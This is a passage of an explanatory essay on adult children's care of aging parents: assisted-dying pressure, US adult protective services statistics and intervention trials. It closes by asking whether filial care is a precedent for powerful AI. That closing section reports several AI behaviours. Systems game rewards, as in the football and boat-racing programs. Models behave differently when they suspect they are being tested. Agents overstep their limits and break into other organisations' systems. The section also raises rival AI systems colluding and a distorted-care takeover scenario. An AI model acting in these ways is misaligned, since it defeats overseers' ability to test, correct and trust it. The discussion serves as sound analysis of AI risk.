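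A waiting period gives a patient time to reconsider or confide in a nurse, but it also gives a persistent relative more time to apply pressure. Oregon waived the wait for 30 percent of the people who received prescriptions in 2025 because they were close to death. A panel is better able to question the family's account, especially if it includes a social worker, as the English bill proposed.

These checks are designed to find pressure from other people. A patient who wants to die mainly to spare her daughter can pass all of them, because she has made the choice freely and may hold to it for months.

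### Relatives who resist a parent's request

Some relatives discourage an assisted death. Canadian patients withdrew 692 requests in 2024, 55 of them at least partly because people important to the patient did not support an assisted death. That category includes clergy, carers and professionals as well as family. Some of these patients may have given in to pressure, while others may have decided not to upset their children.

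Oregon law doesn't require patients to tell their families about an assisted death, and 154 patients since 2001, or 4.3 percent, chose not to. Some of them presumably expected opposition. In Nova Scotia, a woman went to court to stop her husband's assisted death, and the province's appeal court dismissed her case in *Sorenson v. Swinemar* (2020).

The Canadian counts of 45 and 55 cannot show which kind of pressure is more common, because both omit the cases where pressure was most effective. If a parent successfully hides her son's threats, her death is recorded as an ordinary approved case. If her family talks her out of requesting an assisted death, there is no record of her.

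A child can have a financial reason to want a parent to choose assisted dying or to reject it. A son who expects to inherit his mother's house loses part of its value with each month of care home fees, while one who lives there rent-free and relies on her pension benefits from keeping her alive. Most children who object are probably afraid of losing a parent or believe that assisted dying is wrong, but a parent who gives way to them has still lost some control over her own death.

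### Is sparing the family a good reason to die?

People often make sacrifices for their children, such as selling a house or turning down an expensive treatment. On this view, Ruth's concern for Helen is as much her own as her dislike of pain, and a doctor who dismissed it would override her values. The philosopher John Hardwig went further in *Is There a Duty to Die?* (1997), arguing that because families share their lives, a person whose care would ruin relatives' lives may sometimes have a duty to die, even if that person wants to go on living.

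Hardwig's argument makes it harder to separate family pressure from a parent's own sense of being a burden. If Ruth had a duty to die, Helen could remind her of it, and because Helen washes and feeds her, the reminder would be hard to distinguish from a threat. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Ruth may consider the effect on Helen as one of her own reasons, as long as nobody else raises it for her.

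Many supporters of assisted dying appeal to autonomy in general and do not specifically defend relief of burden. In *UK End of Life Bill*, Nugent (2026) writes that his wife's quality of life soared once she had made plans to end her life, and that she eventually died naturally. In Canada, 1,661 people who had requested an assisted death but died of other causes in 2024 had never chosen a date. For some people, then, having the option may matter more than using it. But the option could make a patient who worries about her family feel obliged to explain why she hasn't used it.

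Disabled campaigners and hospice organisations tend to see the fear of being a burden as a sign that care has failed. Tanni Grey-Thompson, a former Paralympic athlete who sits in the House of Lords, argues that people have no real choice if they can get an assisted death but not the care they need to live (Mansfield, *Welsh Labour MPs back fresh push for assisted dying law*). The hospice charities Marie Curie, Hospice UK and St Christopher's take no position on the principle of assisted dying, but warn that end-of-life care is patchy and underfunded (Fox and James, *MPs urged to ‘grasp opportunity’ as assisted dying Bill back in Parliament*).

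The official figures give this argument only partial support. Clinicians reported that 74.1 percent of Canadians who had an assisted death had received palliative care, and that 2.5 percent had needed it and gone without. In Oregon, burden was recorded as a concern for two in five patients, though nearly all were in hospice care. Even with these services, a daughter may still do most of the night care and washing, and the forms don't record what help she had. No one has tested whether patients withdraw their requests when their carers get more help. Until someone does, it makes sense to offer Ruth and Helen that help before treating the burden as fixed, while accepting that Ruth may still want to die.

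### The debate in England and Wales

The House of Commons backed a bill to legalise assisted dying by 55 votes in 2024 and by 23 in 2025. The bill ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026, after members proposed hundreds of amendments. Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced a nearly identical bill in June, and the Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. Opponents cited the possible coercion of vulnerable people and a lack of safeguards for disabled people, according to Boston 25 News' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

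Helping someone to die therefore remains a crime in England and Wales, although families do help relatives travel to Switzerland to die. The courts examine a relative's part only after the death. *Terminally Ill Adults (End Of Life) Bill Rejected* (Pollard and Allum, 2026) describes a husband who helped his wife make the journey. The High Court held that the forfeiture rule, which stops people from inheriting if they unlawfully assisted in the death, applied to him, but it used its powers to let him inherit in full. The rule may deter children who are after an inheritance, but it can also make devoted children hesitate to help. Under the rejected bill, doctors and a panel would have looked for pressure while the patient was still alive.

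In late November, more than 50 Labour MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to make time for another vote. His office replied that Parliament should decide whether to change the law, and that he was concentrating on improving palliative and social care, according to Mansfield.

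## Adult protective services and whether interventions work

Officials usually look into whether a family is mistreating a parent only if someone reports it, whereas assisted dying laws require clinicians to look for family pressure in every case. In the United States, adult protective services investigate reports of mistreatment and offer help. Each state runs its own programme under its own laws.

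### From report to closure

Suppose a nurse notices bruises on the arms of an 82-year-old widow whose son drinks and lives rent-free in her spare room. The nurse phones the adult protective services hotline, as many states legally require. The federal Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023* is the latest national count, compiled from state records. Professionals made 57.4 percent of the reports that agencies investigated, relatives made 13.6 percent, and the alleged victims made 4.7 percent.

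A hotline worker first decides whether the agency has the power to act. The widow's case could end here, because in most states she must have a disability or count as vulnerable in addition to being old. A healthy mother who supports a violent son, a typical victim in the abuser dependency account, may not qualify, but the worker can refer her to the police or another service.

If the agency accepts the report, an investigator contacts the widow, usually within a day, and assesses her health, money and home. The investigator may also talk to relatives, friends and the nurse. After a median of 36 days, the investigator decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. Two-thirds of programmes require a preponderance of evidence, which usually means that the abuse more likely than not happened. The agency may then arrange medical care, legal help or housing, or involve the police. Half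 of all cases close within 43 days.

The widow can refuse help unless a court finds she cannot make sound decisions about her health and safety. In some states she can also end the investigation by refusing to take part. Louisiana gives the people whose cases it investigates a form saying they may accept, decline or withdraw from services, according to the blog of APS TARC, a federally funded centre that advises the agencies. Agencies closed 6.5 percent of confirmed victims' cases because of the client's decision. This right protects her from the paternalism that children often show, but it also means her son can talk her out of accepting help.

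Many parents fear that reporting a child will put them in a care home, and the fear has some basis. Among 76,454 confirmed victims in 18 states, the share known to be living in a nursing home or other residential care rose from 10.4 percent when their cases opened to 17.1 percent when they closed. Illness may have caused many of these moves.

### Where cases drop out

| Fiscal year 2023 | Number | What happens to the rest |
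|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,531,766 | Agencies reject 42.2%, often because the person or place is outside their powers |
| Reports accepted | 885,267 | Agencies cannot complete some investigations |
| People investigated | 876,236 | Investigators do not confirm maltreatment for 65.4% |
| Confirmed victims | 303,338 | More than half receive no services through the agency |
| Confirmed victims who received services | About 138,000 | |

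The first two rows cover 50 of the 56 state and territorial programmes, and the others cover slightly different groups. A person who was in several investigations is counted more than once.

Most adult protective services work does not involve abuse by adult children. About 65 percent of confirmed victims were neglecting themselves, for example by hoarding or going without food, and the other 105,000 or so were mistreated only by other people. Where agencies recorded the abuser's relationship to the victim, 23.4 percent of abusers were the victim's child, 10 percent were a spouse and 35.7 percent were unrelated. If those shares hold nationally, children were responsible for roughly 25,000 of the 105,000 cases. Some of the victims were disabled adults under 60.

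Whether investigators confirm maltreatment depends heavily on the state. Texas confirmed it for 58 percent of the people it investigated, compared with 2 percent in West Virginia and Wyoming. Families cannot differ that much between states, so state rules and practices must explain most of the gap. In Texas, 95.7 percent of confirmed victims were neglecting themselves. Investigators confirm 45.7 percent of self-neglect allegations and 21 percent of physical abuse allegations, probably because they can see an empty fridge on a visit but cannot tell from a bruise who caused it.

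Programmes are also understaffed. In 2023 they had about 9,000 hotline workers and investigators, roughly one for every hundred accepted reports. Doug Chalgian, a Michigan lawyer quoted in Capital News Service's *New federal rules strengthen safety net for elders in care settings* (2026), said the agencies could not investigate every case and dealt mostly with the worst. A document from the Arizona Department of Economic Security quotes a warning that overloaded investigators may skip home visits or accept suspicious explanations for injuries.

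### The first federal rule

Adult protective services agencies had no federal regulations until 2024. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Protective Services Functions and Grants Programs* (2024) took effect that June, and states have until 8 May 2028 to comply. They must offer at least two ways to report abuse at any hour, adopt policies on conflicts of interest, work with the police and Medicaid agencies, and submit annual performance data. The regulations' common definitions should make state figures easier to compare.

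The Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) puts dedicated federal funding for these services at $30 million in 2026, the same as in each of the three previous years. States estimated that they spent $480 million from all sources in 2022, or about $560 for each report they accepted that year.

### What trials have found

The main review of attempts to prevent elder abuse is Baker, Francis and colleagues' *Interventions for preventing abuse in the elderly* (2016), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers searched 19 databases and found seven eligible studies, with 1,924 older people and 740 others, such as carers and nursing home staff. All seven had a comparison group and five were described as randomised, but their quality was low and the reviewers could draw no firm conclusion about whether anything reduced abuse. One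 study had only 16 participants, according to Medical Xpress' *Desperate need for elder abuse prevention research, says new report* (2016). The most hopeful result was that teaching coping skills to carers of people with dementia reduced the carers' depression and anxiety.

Relieving carers' distress does not necessarily make them less abusive. The best test of this is a trial of START, an English coping course for family carers of people with dementia, because researchers randomly assigned carers to the course or to usual care and then asked about abuse. Claudia Cooper and her colleagues found that the course made carers less anxious and depressed, but they found no evidence that it reduced abusive behaviour. This is only moderate evidence against the theory that caregiver stress causes abuse, because the researchers often stepped in when carers in either group disclosed worrying abuse,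 which could have hidden a benefit of the course.

A small American trial of COACH, a coaching programme for family carers, had a better result. Coached carers reported no mistreatment afterwards, while some carers in the comparison group still did. But the follow-up lasted only months, and carers may be reluctant to admit mistreatment after weeks of support from a sympathetic coach.

In an older New York experiment, Robert Davis and Juanjo Medina-Ariza (2001) tested an approach closer to enforcement among public housing residents who had reported elder abuse to the police. Some randomly chosen households received a follow-up visit from a police officer and a counsellor, and some housing projects received education about elder abuse. Households that got both later reported more abuse than the others. The visits may have angered the abusers, or they may have made victims more willing to report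 abuse.

Programmes that work only with victims don't address the abuser's debts, drinking or need for a home. In RISE, used in the United States and Canada, an advocate works with both the older person and the person harming them, and on the relationship between them. The advocate helps the older person make decisions, strengthens their social support, and uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change. For a widow whose son abuses her, this might mean finding him treatment and a flat, so that she can be safe without cutting him off.

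*Seven candidate interventions to address abuse of older people* (Campo-Tena, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) lists RISE among seven programmes ready for rigorous testing. Of the seven, only RISE works with relatives who may be causing harm, and its effect on abuse is still uncertain. Maine has given permanent funding to a programme that connects clients of adult protective services to continuing advocacy, after a pilot the state called successful, according to Bar Harbor Story's *Updated Roadmap highlights accomplishments combatting elder abuse since 2021* (2026).

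Financial measures have had little testing. WHO lists money management programmes among the ways to prevent abuse. SAFE, an American programme that combines community education with personal financial coaching, is also among the seven candidates. The Virginia Tech study of bank staff covered scams as well as thefts by relatives. There seems to be no controlled trial of whether bank alerts or trusted contacts stop children from stealing from their parents.

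### Why a list of promising programmes proves little

*Intervention accelerator to prevent and respond to abuse of older people* (Campo-Tena, Farzana and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 89 promising programmes, built from new searches and WHO's *A mega-map of reviews on abuse of older people*, an interactive guide to existing reviews. The database includes 101 evaluations or descriptions of these programmes. Only 28 were randomised trials, and another 31 compared people before and after a programme with no control group.

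The database lists candidates for testing, so it left out studies whose results were negative or statistically insignificant. START's result on abuse would not qualify. This makes the database a poor guide to how often programmes work. If researchers tested 200 useless programmes, about five would appear to help by chance at the usual standard of significance, and only those five could qualify.

Most of the programmes are also aimed at the wrong people if the goal is to change how children behave. Under either account of why children abuse, the child has to change or the parent has to get away. Of the 101 evaluations or descriptions, nine concerned unpaid carers at risk of abusing someone, three concerned known abusers, and 48 concerned older people who had suffered abuse or were at risk of it.

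Neglect is probably the most common serious mistreatment by adult children, but *Updated systematic review to identify interventions to combat elder neglect targeting caregivers* (Park, Costantini and colleagues, 2024) found that few programmes for unpaid carers had tried to reduce it. Some of the firmest evidence comes from randomised trials in care homes, which suggest that programmes for staff modestly reduce the use of physical restraints.

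### Why good trials are rare

Severe abuse is uncommon, so trials need to be very large. If a programme halved the share of older people physically abused by a child, from 0.3 to 0.15 percent a year, a trial would need about 31,000 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. That is sixteen times as many older people as in all seven studies in the Cochrane review. A trial that recruited only carers of people with dementia could be much smaller. About 10 percent of these carers admit physical abuse, so about 860 participants would give the same chance of detecting a halving.

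A successful programme can also look harmful if it encourages people to disclose abuse. For example, two groups might each start with 100 abused parents. In the group without the programme, 30 tell an interviewer about the abuse. In the other group, the programme stops the abuse of 40 parents, and 36 of the remaining 60 tell an interviewer. The researchers would record 36 cases against 30 and might conclude that the programme had made things worse. The New York experiment may have had this problem.

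Researchers cannot ethically create a comparison group by withholding help from people they know to be in danger. State law also requires agencies to respond to reports, so a trial can usually test only an addition to the ordinary service, such as RISE. Every state has a programme, so researchers cannot compare states with and without one either.

Most evaluations are also too short to show whether abuse returns. Of the 47 in the WHO-led database that gave a duration, 29 lasted six months or less. Among confirmed victims in the national data, 39.4 percent had been reported before. That figure doesn't show that the agencies failed, because people with the most serious problems are the most likely to be reported again, and many of the victims had neglected themselves.

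### How much good conduct comes from enforcement

Adult protective services agencies are unlikely to confirm abuse by a child who hits a parent. Children made up 26.7 percent of the abusers in confirmed physical abuse cases, which implies about 7,100 such cases nationally. If 0.3 percent of older Americans suffer physical abuse by a child each year, there are at least 173,000 victims, and agencies confirm about 4 percent of them. The lowest corrected rate of abuse raises that share to about 8 percent, and the highest lowers it to about 1 percent.

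Few of these findings are known to reach the police. Agencies recorded working with police or prosecutors in 11.4 percent of confirmed victims' cases of all kinds, though the information was missing for more than half. Police also hear about some assaults directly.

Fear of adult protective services is therefore unlikely to be what stops most children from abusing their parents. If it were, abuse should be much more common than surveys suggest, since so many children could get away with it. Dementia studies also support this, because most children in them reported no violence towards a parent who could hardly have complained.

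This argument has limits, because people may overestimate their chance of being caught. A son may know nothing about adult protective services but still fear arrest, or worry about what his sister will say if she sees a bruise. Disapproval from relatives, neighbours and the family doctor also restrains people, and no study has separated its effect from that of affection or conscience. The lack of good trials also doesn't show that the agencies achieve nothing. An investigator who gets a violent son out of his mother's house has helped her a great deal, even if the visit has no measurable effect on how other sons behave.

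Enforcement does even less to explain why children give care, because most of the millions who help a parent every week could stop without breaking any law.

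## Whether the care of aging parents is a precedent for powerful AI

Most children who could neglect or hurt a frail parent without anyone finding out do neither. Some writers on artificial intelligence find this restraint encouraging. They expect AI systems to become more capable than the people who build them, and an old woman who lives safely with a much stronger son likewise depends on someone she raised.

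The argument has five steps:

1. Children start out weaker than their parents and often end up with more strength, mental capacity, money and legal authority.
2. Most of them help a parent who needs it, and few do the parent grave harm.
3. Greater power therefore does not by itself lead the stronger party to harm the weaker one.
4. People shape AI systems, much as parents shape children.
5. AI systems that become more powerful than people may therefore treat them about as well as most children treat their parents.

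The first three steps hold up fairly well. In a typical year, adult children physically abuse roughly one older person in 300 and neglect perhaps one in 50, although surveys may miss most neglect.

The third step, however, counts only against the claim that any much stronger party will harm a weaker one, which few critics of powerful AI believe. People who worry about AI usually fear that an AI system's aims will differ from people's and that its power will let it pursue them anyway. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people want or what is good for them. Both sides can agree that it is safe to depend on a powerful party with the right motives. They disagree about the fourth step and about whether training can give an AI system motives like those of an adult child who cares for a parent.

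The care of parents is also only one example of a power gap. People have far more power over chickens than Paul has over Irene, and most chickens fare badly as a result.

### AI as humanity's child

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized the image of AI as a child in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which he welcomed. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* argues that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out when people can no longer contribute. Moravec thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement before then, because "some biological children can be convinced to care for elderly parents" and people could similarly create "tame" superintelligences, machines far more intelligent than any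 human.

Moravec underestimated how much adult children help their parents, since millions do so every week. In 1995 he told *Wired* magazine that robots would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it, according to a database of predictions at Elon University. The bigger weakness in this comparison is that parents die of old age whether or not they have children, while humanity has no fixed lifespan. If machines replaced humanity, however gently, people would lose a future they could otherwise have had.

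Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) also does not rely on the machines' affection to fund human retirement. Voters tax fully automated companies and share out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Only people ever have the vote, and designers build laws into the companies' software. This is closer to a state pension, which a widow receives whether or not her children are fond of her, than to a daughter who moves in to help.

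Hans Moravec expected household robots to show something like love. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that a robot designed to serve would estimate what made its owner happy and do more of it, and that observers would call this loving. That love would come from the designer and have little to do with upbringing. The retirement he imagined for humanity might also be less dignified than it sounds. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article about his later book, he thought people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

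Mo Gawdat, a former Google X executive, puts more weight on upbringing. In *Scary Smart* (2021) he argues that AI systems, like children, learn from how people behave, so everyone should try to set them a good example. His example is Superman, an infant with enormous powers who turned out well because a decent couple raised him.

Research on families gives Gawdat's view some support, because parents who spent more time with their children tended to get more help from them decades later. But a good upbringing builds on a capacity for affection that children already have, and it is uncertain whether an AI system has anything similar. Ordinary users also have much less influence over an AI system than parents have over a child, since the company that builds it chooses what it learns from and which behaviour to reward.

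In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that AI researchers learn from people who raise children. Parents have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Gopnik argues that this freedom is useful because each generation faces a different world. She also argues that the results have mostly served the human community, "at least, so far".

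Children's freedom to reject a duty to their parents is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that AI will look after people. Some estranged children no longer believe that family ties bind for life, and now think those ties depend on respect. Society can cope with this because most other children still care for their parents. But if an AI system that ran people's food supply changed its mind in a similar way, they might not survive.

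### AI as the mother

In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI systems so that they would care about people. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. His proposal puts people in the role of the baby rather than the aging parent, so research on how adults treat their aging parents doesn't bear on it directly. The relevant evidence would be how parents treat small children.

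Hinton's version has more support in biology, because many more species care for their young than for their parents. But a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can make her get up at three in the morning, while she decides where it lives and what it eats. Her care is also supposed to help the baby grow up until it no longer needs her, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for humanity.

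*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also compares a superintelligence to a parent. The post recommends that the superintelligence let people make small mistakes, withdraw its support as they become more capable, and put their lives before its own. It rejects comparing AI to humanity's child because children come after their parents, which makes the replacement of people seem inevitable. This objection applies to Moravec, who expected people to be replaced. It is weaker against the hope that AI will look after people, because a daughter can care for her mother for years without taking her place.

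### Why filial care evolved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. On the book's website, in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, they reject the comparison between AI and children who care for their parents. They point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but children care for their parents in only a few species, and not even in all primates.

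One account links human filial care to cooperative breeding, in which grown offspring stay with the family and help to look after younger relatives. On this account, large brains gave humans a long childhood that required a lot of care. People also did better in groups, which could drive off predators, hunt large animals and pass on skills. Older children could mind their siblings, and old people could look after grandchildren and teach them. Keeping an aging mother alive therefore helped a person's siblings or children to survive, which spread the genes behind filial care. Cultures that taught filial duty also had an advantage.

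Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this is likely to be true of AI. Engineers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a program's internal numbers so that it does better at a task. The systems have no siblings to raise, and they gain no grandchildren by keeping people alive.

Evolutionary history explains how filial care began, but something else might produce it today. A son who sits up all night with his father is not thinking about reproduction. Culture can also attach the duty to people who are not blood relatives, as in rural China, where a married woman's duty may pass to her husband's parents. But a daughter-in-law is human, with the same capacity for affection and shame as a daughter. And in America stepchildren are less likely than biological children to help a parent, so the duty does not transfer easily even between people. The evolutionary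 argument does not rule out an AI system that cares about people, but it removes the main reason to expect that one would by default.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if an AI system did acquire something like filial care, the result would probably be bad, because the care would be distorted. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but it produced people who care about things that used to go along with having children, such as sex, and who now use contraception. Training an AI system to love its "parents" might similarly make it care about things that only resemble love. They imagine one system that keeps people alive against their will, and another that stops people from having children and gives the last generation a modestly comfortable home while it takes the rest of the universe. A system with distorted care could be worse than an indifferent one, because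 it would have a reason to keep people in a state they hated.

Milder distortions are common in families. Paul moved Irene into a care home against her wishes because he was frightened for her. Relatives who try to predict a patient's choices are wrong about a third of the time. Paul's mistakes are limited because he knows from his own life what it is like to be bored, cold or embarrassed, and because someone else can overrule him. Distorted care would be most dangerous in an AI system that nobody could correct.

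### What AI systems learn from people

People who are more hopeful about AI reply that an AI system could pick up human concerns from its training, without a human evolutionary history. Companies train chatbots on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many accounts of people caring for their parents and of others admiring them for it, and then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Developers also have an advantage over natural selection, which had no goal, because they can aim for good conduct, test for it and retrain a system that falls short.

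*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes how AI training has changed. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule that gives the machine points, and the machine learns to collect them. In a later method, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a person's goal from their behavior and adopts it. Eighteen-month-old children do something similar when they see an adult reaching for an object and hand it over. In a third method, people compare two attempts and pick the better one. In 2017, researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip after a few hundred comparisons, which took about an hour. Companies later used it to train chatbots.

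Christian compares the first method to a manager's relationship with a subordinate and the second to a teacher's relationship with an apprentice. He thinks the changes have brought training closer to a caring relationship, but that large gaps remain.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect human preferences to "rub off" on AI systems through training, and they expect any connection between the two to be strange and complicated. A system can understand devotion well enough to predict what a devoted daughter would write without being devoted itself. Similarly, a con man who poses as a widow's grandson understands her love for the boy but doesn't share it. Human writing also includes many accounts of sons stealing from their mothers.

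Christian's examples of failed rewards support the doubters. Two graduate students built a program to play simulated football and rewarded it with a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate next to the ball, taking possession many times a second. Another program, trained to earn points in a boat-racing game, left the course and drove in circles collecting bonus items. A system trained on people's approval has a similar incentive to produce whatever they approve of, even when it isn't good for them.

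Children exploit rewards too. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was force-feeding the boy water. But as Christian notes, rewards are only a tactic in raising children, and care depends on something else. Most children who game a reward also have some affection for the people around them. Nobody knows how much there is to an AI system besides its training.

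The optimists are probably right that human writing makes AI systems less alien than the evolutionary argument implies. Chatbots usually answer a question about a lonely father much as a kind person would. But these answers cannot establish whether they would still act kindly if they had to give something up to do so, or if people could no longer correct them.

### How AI systems behave so far

Researchers cannot observe a child's motives, so they look at what the child does, particularly when the parent can no longer pay or complain. Judging AI systems by what they do gives mixed results. Most everyday use is harmless, and the system cards that companies published in 2026, which report how new models did in safety tests, describe models that usually refuse dangerous requests.

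Some AI models behave differently when they suspect that they are being tested, so good test results are less reassuring. Similarly, a nurse learns little from a calm visit if the son knew she was coming. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also exceeded their authority. In 2026, companies disclosed that some had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

These systems do not yet have the kind of power over people that Paul had over Irene by the time she was 88. Companies can still retrain them or switch them off, so their good conduct is like that of a teenager who needs his parents' money. Their misconduct is more informative because it happened while people still had control. Some of these agents seem to have overstepped their limits to complete an assigned task, rather than out of hostility, but that would not make a more powerful system safe.

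The most useful evidence about how children behave when no one is watching came from families living with dementia. Similar evidence about AI is difficult to get, because a system clever enough to matter may detect that it is being tested.

### Care that makes people helpless

An AI system that cared about people might still harm them by doing too much for them. Christian discusses E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in small rooms while a machine supplies their food and medicine. He also discusses Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), about a family in a fully automated house, where the children are appalled at the idea of tying their own shoes. Christian concludes that true care must help people care for each other and stop needing care.

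Most care for aging parents would fail the second part of that test, since few 88-year-old parents become independent again. Christian accepts that care late in life is different, but says it should still prepare the person for experiences of their own, including death.

The cause of the dependence is different too. Irene needed help because she broke her hip and her memory failed, and she would have needed it whatever Paul did. Healthy people who let machines do everything could become dependent because of the help. This happens on a small scale in families. A daughter may button her father's shirt every morning because it is quicker, and find a year later that he can no longer do it himself.

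*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) builds on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people might forget how to run their own civilisation and become like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks they could lose something more basic, their ability to care about anything. He treats caring as a set of skills that need practice. People have to notice what matters to them, put a vague concern into words, commit themselves without a guarantee of success, and make and keep promises to each other. If a woman has an AI system write to her estranged brother, she may save an hour, but she misses the chance to work out what she wants to say to him.

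Rousse makes a philosophical argument and does not measure whether anyone has lost these skills. Research on family care suggests that helping a parent often brings parent and child closer, and some of that closeness might disappear if a machine took over. But caring also harms many carers' health or finances, and they might be glad of the help.

Preventing this kind of helplessness could also lead to paternalism. Christian points out that good carers sometimes refuse a request, as when a parent stops a child from putting metal into an electrical socket. He considers several justifications, including what the child's future self would want and what is objectively good for the child. Adult children use the same reasons to overrule parents who can decide for themselves. An AI system that refused to help adults so that they would stay capable would also be overruling them. People could avoid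 this by choosing which tasks to keep, as a father might ask his daughter to let him do up his own buttons.

### Comparing the conditions

Even if AI systems had motives as good as those of an average son or daughter, they would act under very different conditions.

| Condition | Adult children | Powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the motive | Evolved capacity for attachment, shared life and social norms | Human writing and training, with uncertain results |
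| Outside enforcement by equals | Siblings, neighbours, police and courts | People may be too weak, which leaves other AI systems |
| Size of the power gap | Limited, and the parent may still have money or legal rights | Could be far larger |
| Duration of the power gap | Usually some years, and the child ages too | No natural end |
| Observation before power passes | Usually several decades | Often months of testing |

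Outside enforcement limits how much harm a bad child can do. Most children treat their parents decently even though abuse rarely comes to official notice, but some do not. If a neighbour hears screaming, the police can force their way in and remove a violent son, because together they are much stronger than he is. If an AI system were stronger than every person and institution, nobody could stop it once it had started to do harm.

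It also matters that Paul had the advantage over Irene in every respect only at the end of her life, and that he will grow old himself. People who expect to need care one day have a reason to support the idea that the strong should look after the weak. An AI system does not age, but it might expect a more powerful system to replace it. That could give it a similar reason, but only if it cared what happened to it afterwards.

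A parent can usually watch a child for several decades before needing help. Irene had known Paul for more than fifty years when she signed her power of attorney at 81, and she could have chosen someone else. Even long acquaintance doesn't guarantee a good choice, since she misjudged Paul in the hypothetical where he is dishonest. Companies release new AI models every few months, and good conduct by one model is only partial evidence about the next.

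Developers have one advantage over parents because they can put an AI system through thousands of invented situations and try out changes on a copy. A mother cannot find out in advance how her son would treat her if she had dementia. Such testing could largely make up for developers having less time with a system than parents have with a child, provided the system behaves the same way in invented situations as in real ones.

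### A million families and one system

Families also fail separately, whereas copies of one AI system could all fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million parents each depend on a different child, and that each child independently has a 2 percent chance of failing them badly. Now suppose the same million parents depend on copies of a single AI system, which has a 2 percent chance of a flaw that makes every copy fail.

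| | A million separate children | A million copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people failed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that nobody is failed | Practically zero | 98% |
| Chance that everyone is failed | Practically zero | 2% |

Suppose a million people each depend on their own child, or all depend on a single AI system, and each child or the system has a 2 percent chance of failing. The average number of victims is 20,000 in both cases. With separate children, the actual number would nearly always be within a few hundred of that, and the other 980,000 or so families could still run the hospitals and courts that help the victims. With a single system, there would usually be no victims, but in the 2 percent of cases where it failed, it would fail everyone, and nobody would be left to help.

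If a new AI system replaced the old one each year, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of failing everyone, the chance of at least one such failure would pass 50 percent after 35 years (1 − 0.98³⁵). Families, by contrast, can keep failing at the same rate indefinitely without all failing at once.

Real cases would be less extreme. A recession can strain many families in the same year, and a flaw in an AI system might show up only in certain situations. Nobody knows the chance of a general failure, which could be much lower or higher than 2 percent. Even so, a failure rate that society can tolerate among adult children might be far too high for an AI system on which everyone depends.

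### Whether rival AI systems could restrain each other

To address the lack of equals, the science fiction writer David Brin has proposed making AI systems compete and hold each other to account. In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, he argued that societies restrain powerful people this way, as with rival lawyers and companies. The AI systems would have separate, traceable identities and earn rewards for exposing each other's misconduct.

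Moravec had suggested something similar in *The Age of Robots*. Automated companies would have built-in rules requiring them to act together against any company that broke the law, by refusing to trade with it or even by force. Competition law would split up companies that grew too large, so that none could dominate.

Having several systems would help a great deal if their failures were independent. Suppose ten systems each served 100,000 of the million people and each had a 2 percent chance of failing. The chance of all ten failing at once would be about one in a hundred million billion (0.02¹⁰). But if half of each system's risk came from a flaw that all ten shared, the chance would be about 1 percent. Shared flaws are plausible because companies train their systems on much of the same writing and with similar methods.

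Rivals can also collude, just as two children with a joint power of attorney may agree to split their mother's savings between themselves. Brin's rewards for exposing misconduct are meant to prevent this, but they would work only if people could still decide who had earned a reward and pay it.

The systems would also need a reason to protect people as well as themselves. A sister who finds out that her brother is stealing usually steps in because she loves their mother, or at least because she expects to inherit part of the house. Rival AI systems might police thefts from one another but ignore what happened to people.

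Moravec's companies would have a financial reason to look after people, because they would earn most of their income from human customers. But the customers' money would come from taxes on the same companies, so the arrangement would depend on voters' ability to collect those taxes. Moravec expected the arrangement to fail in space, where companies beyond the reach of voters and taxes would rewrite themselves, and the laws built into them would matter less and less.
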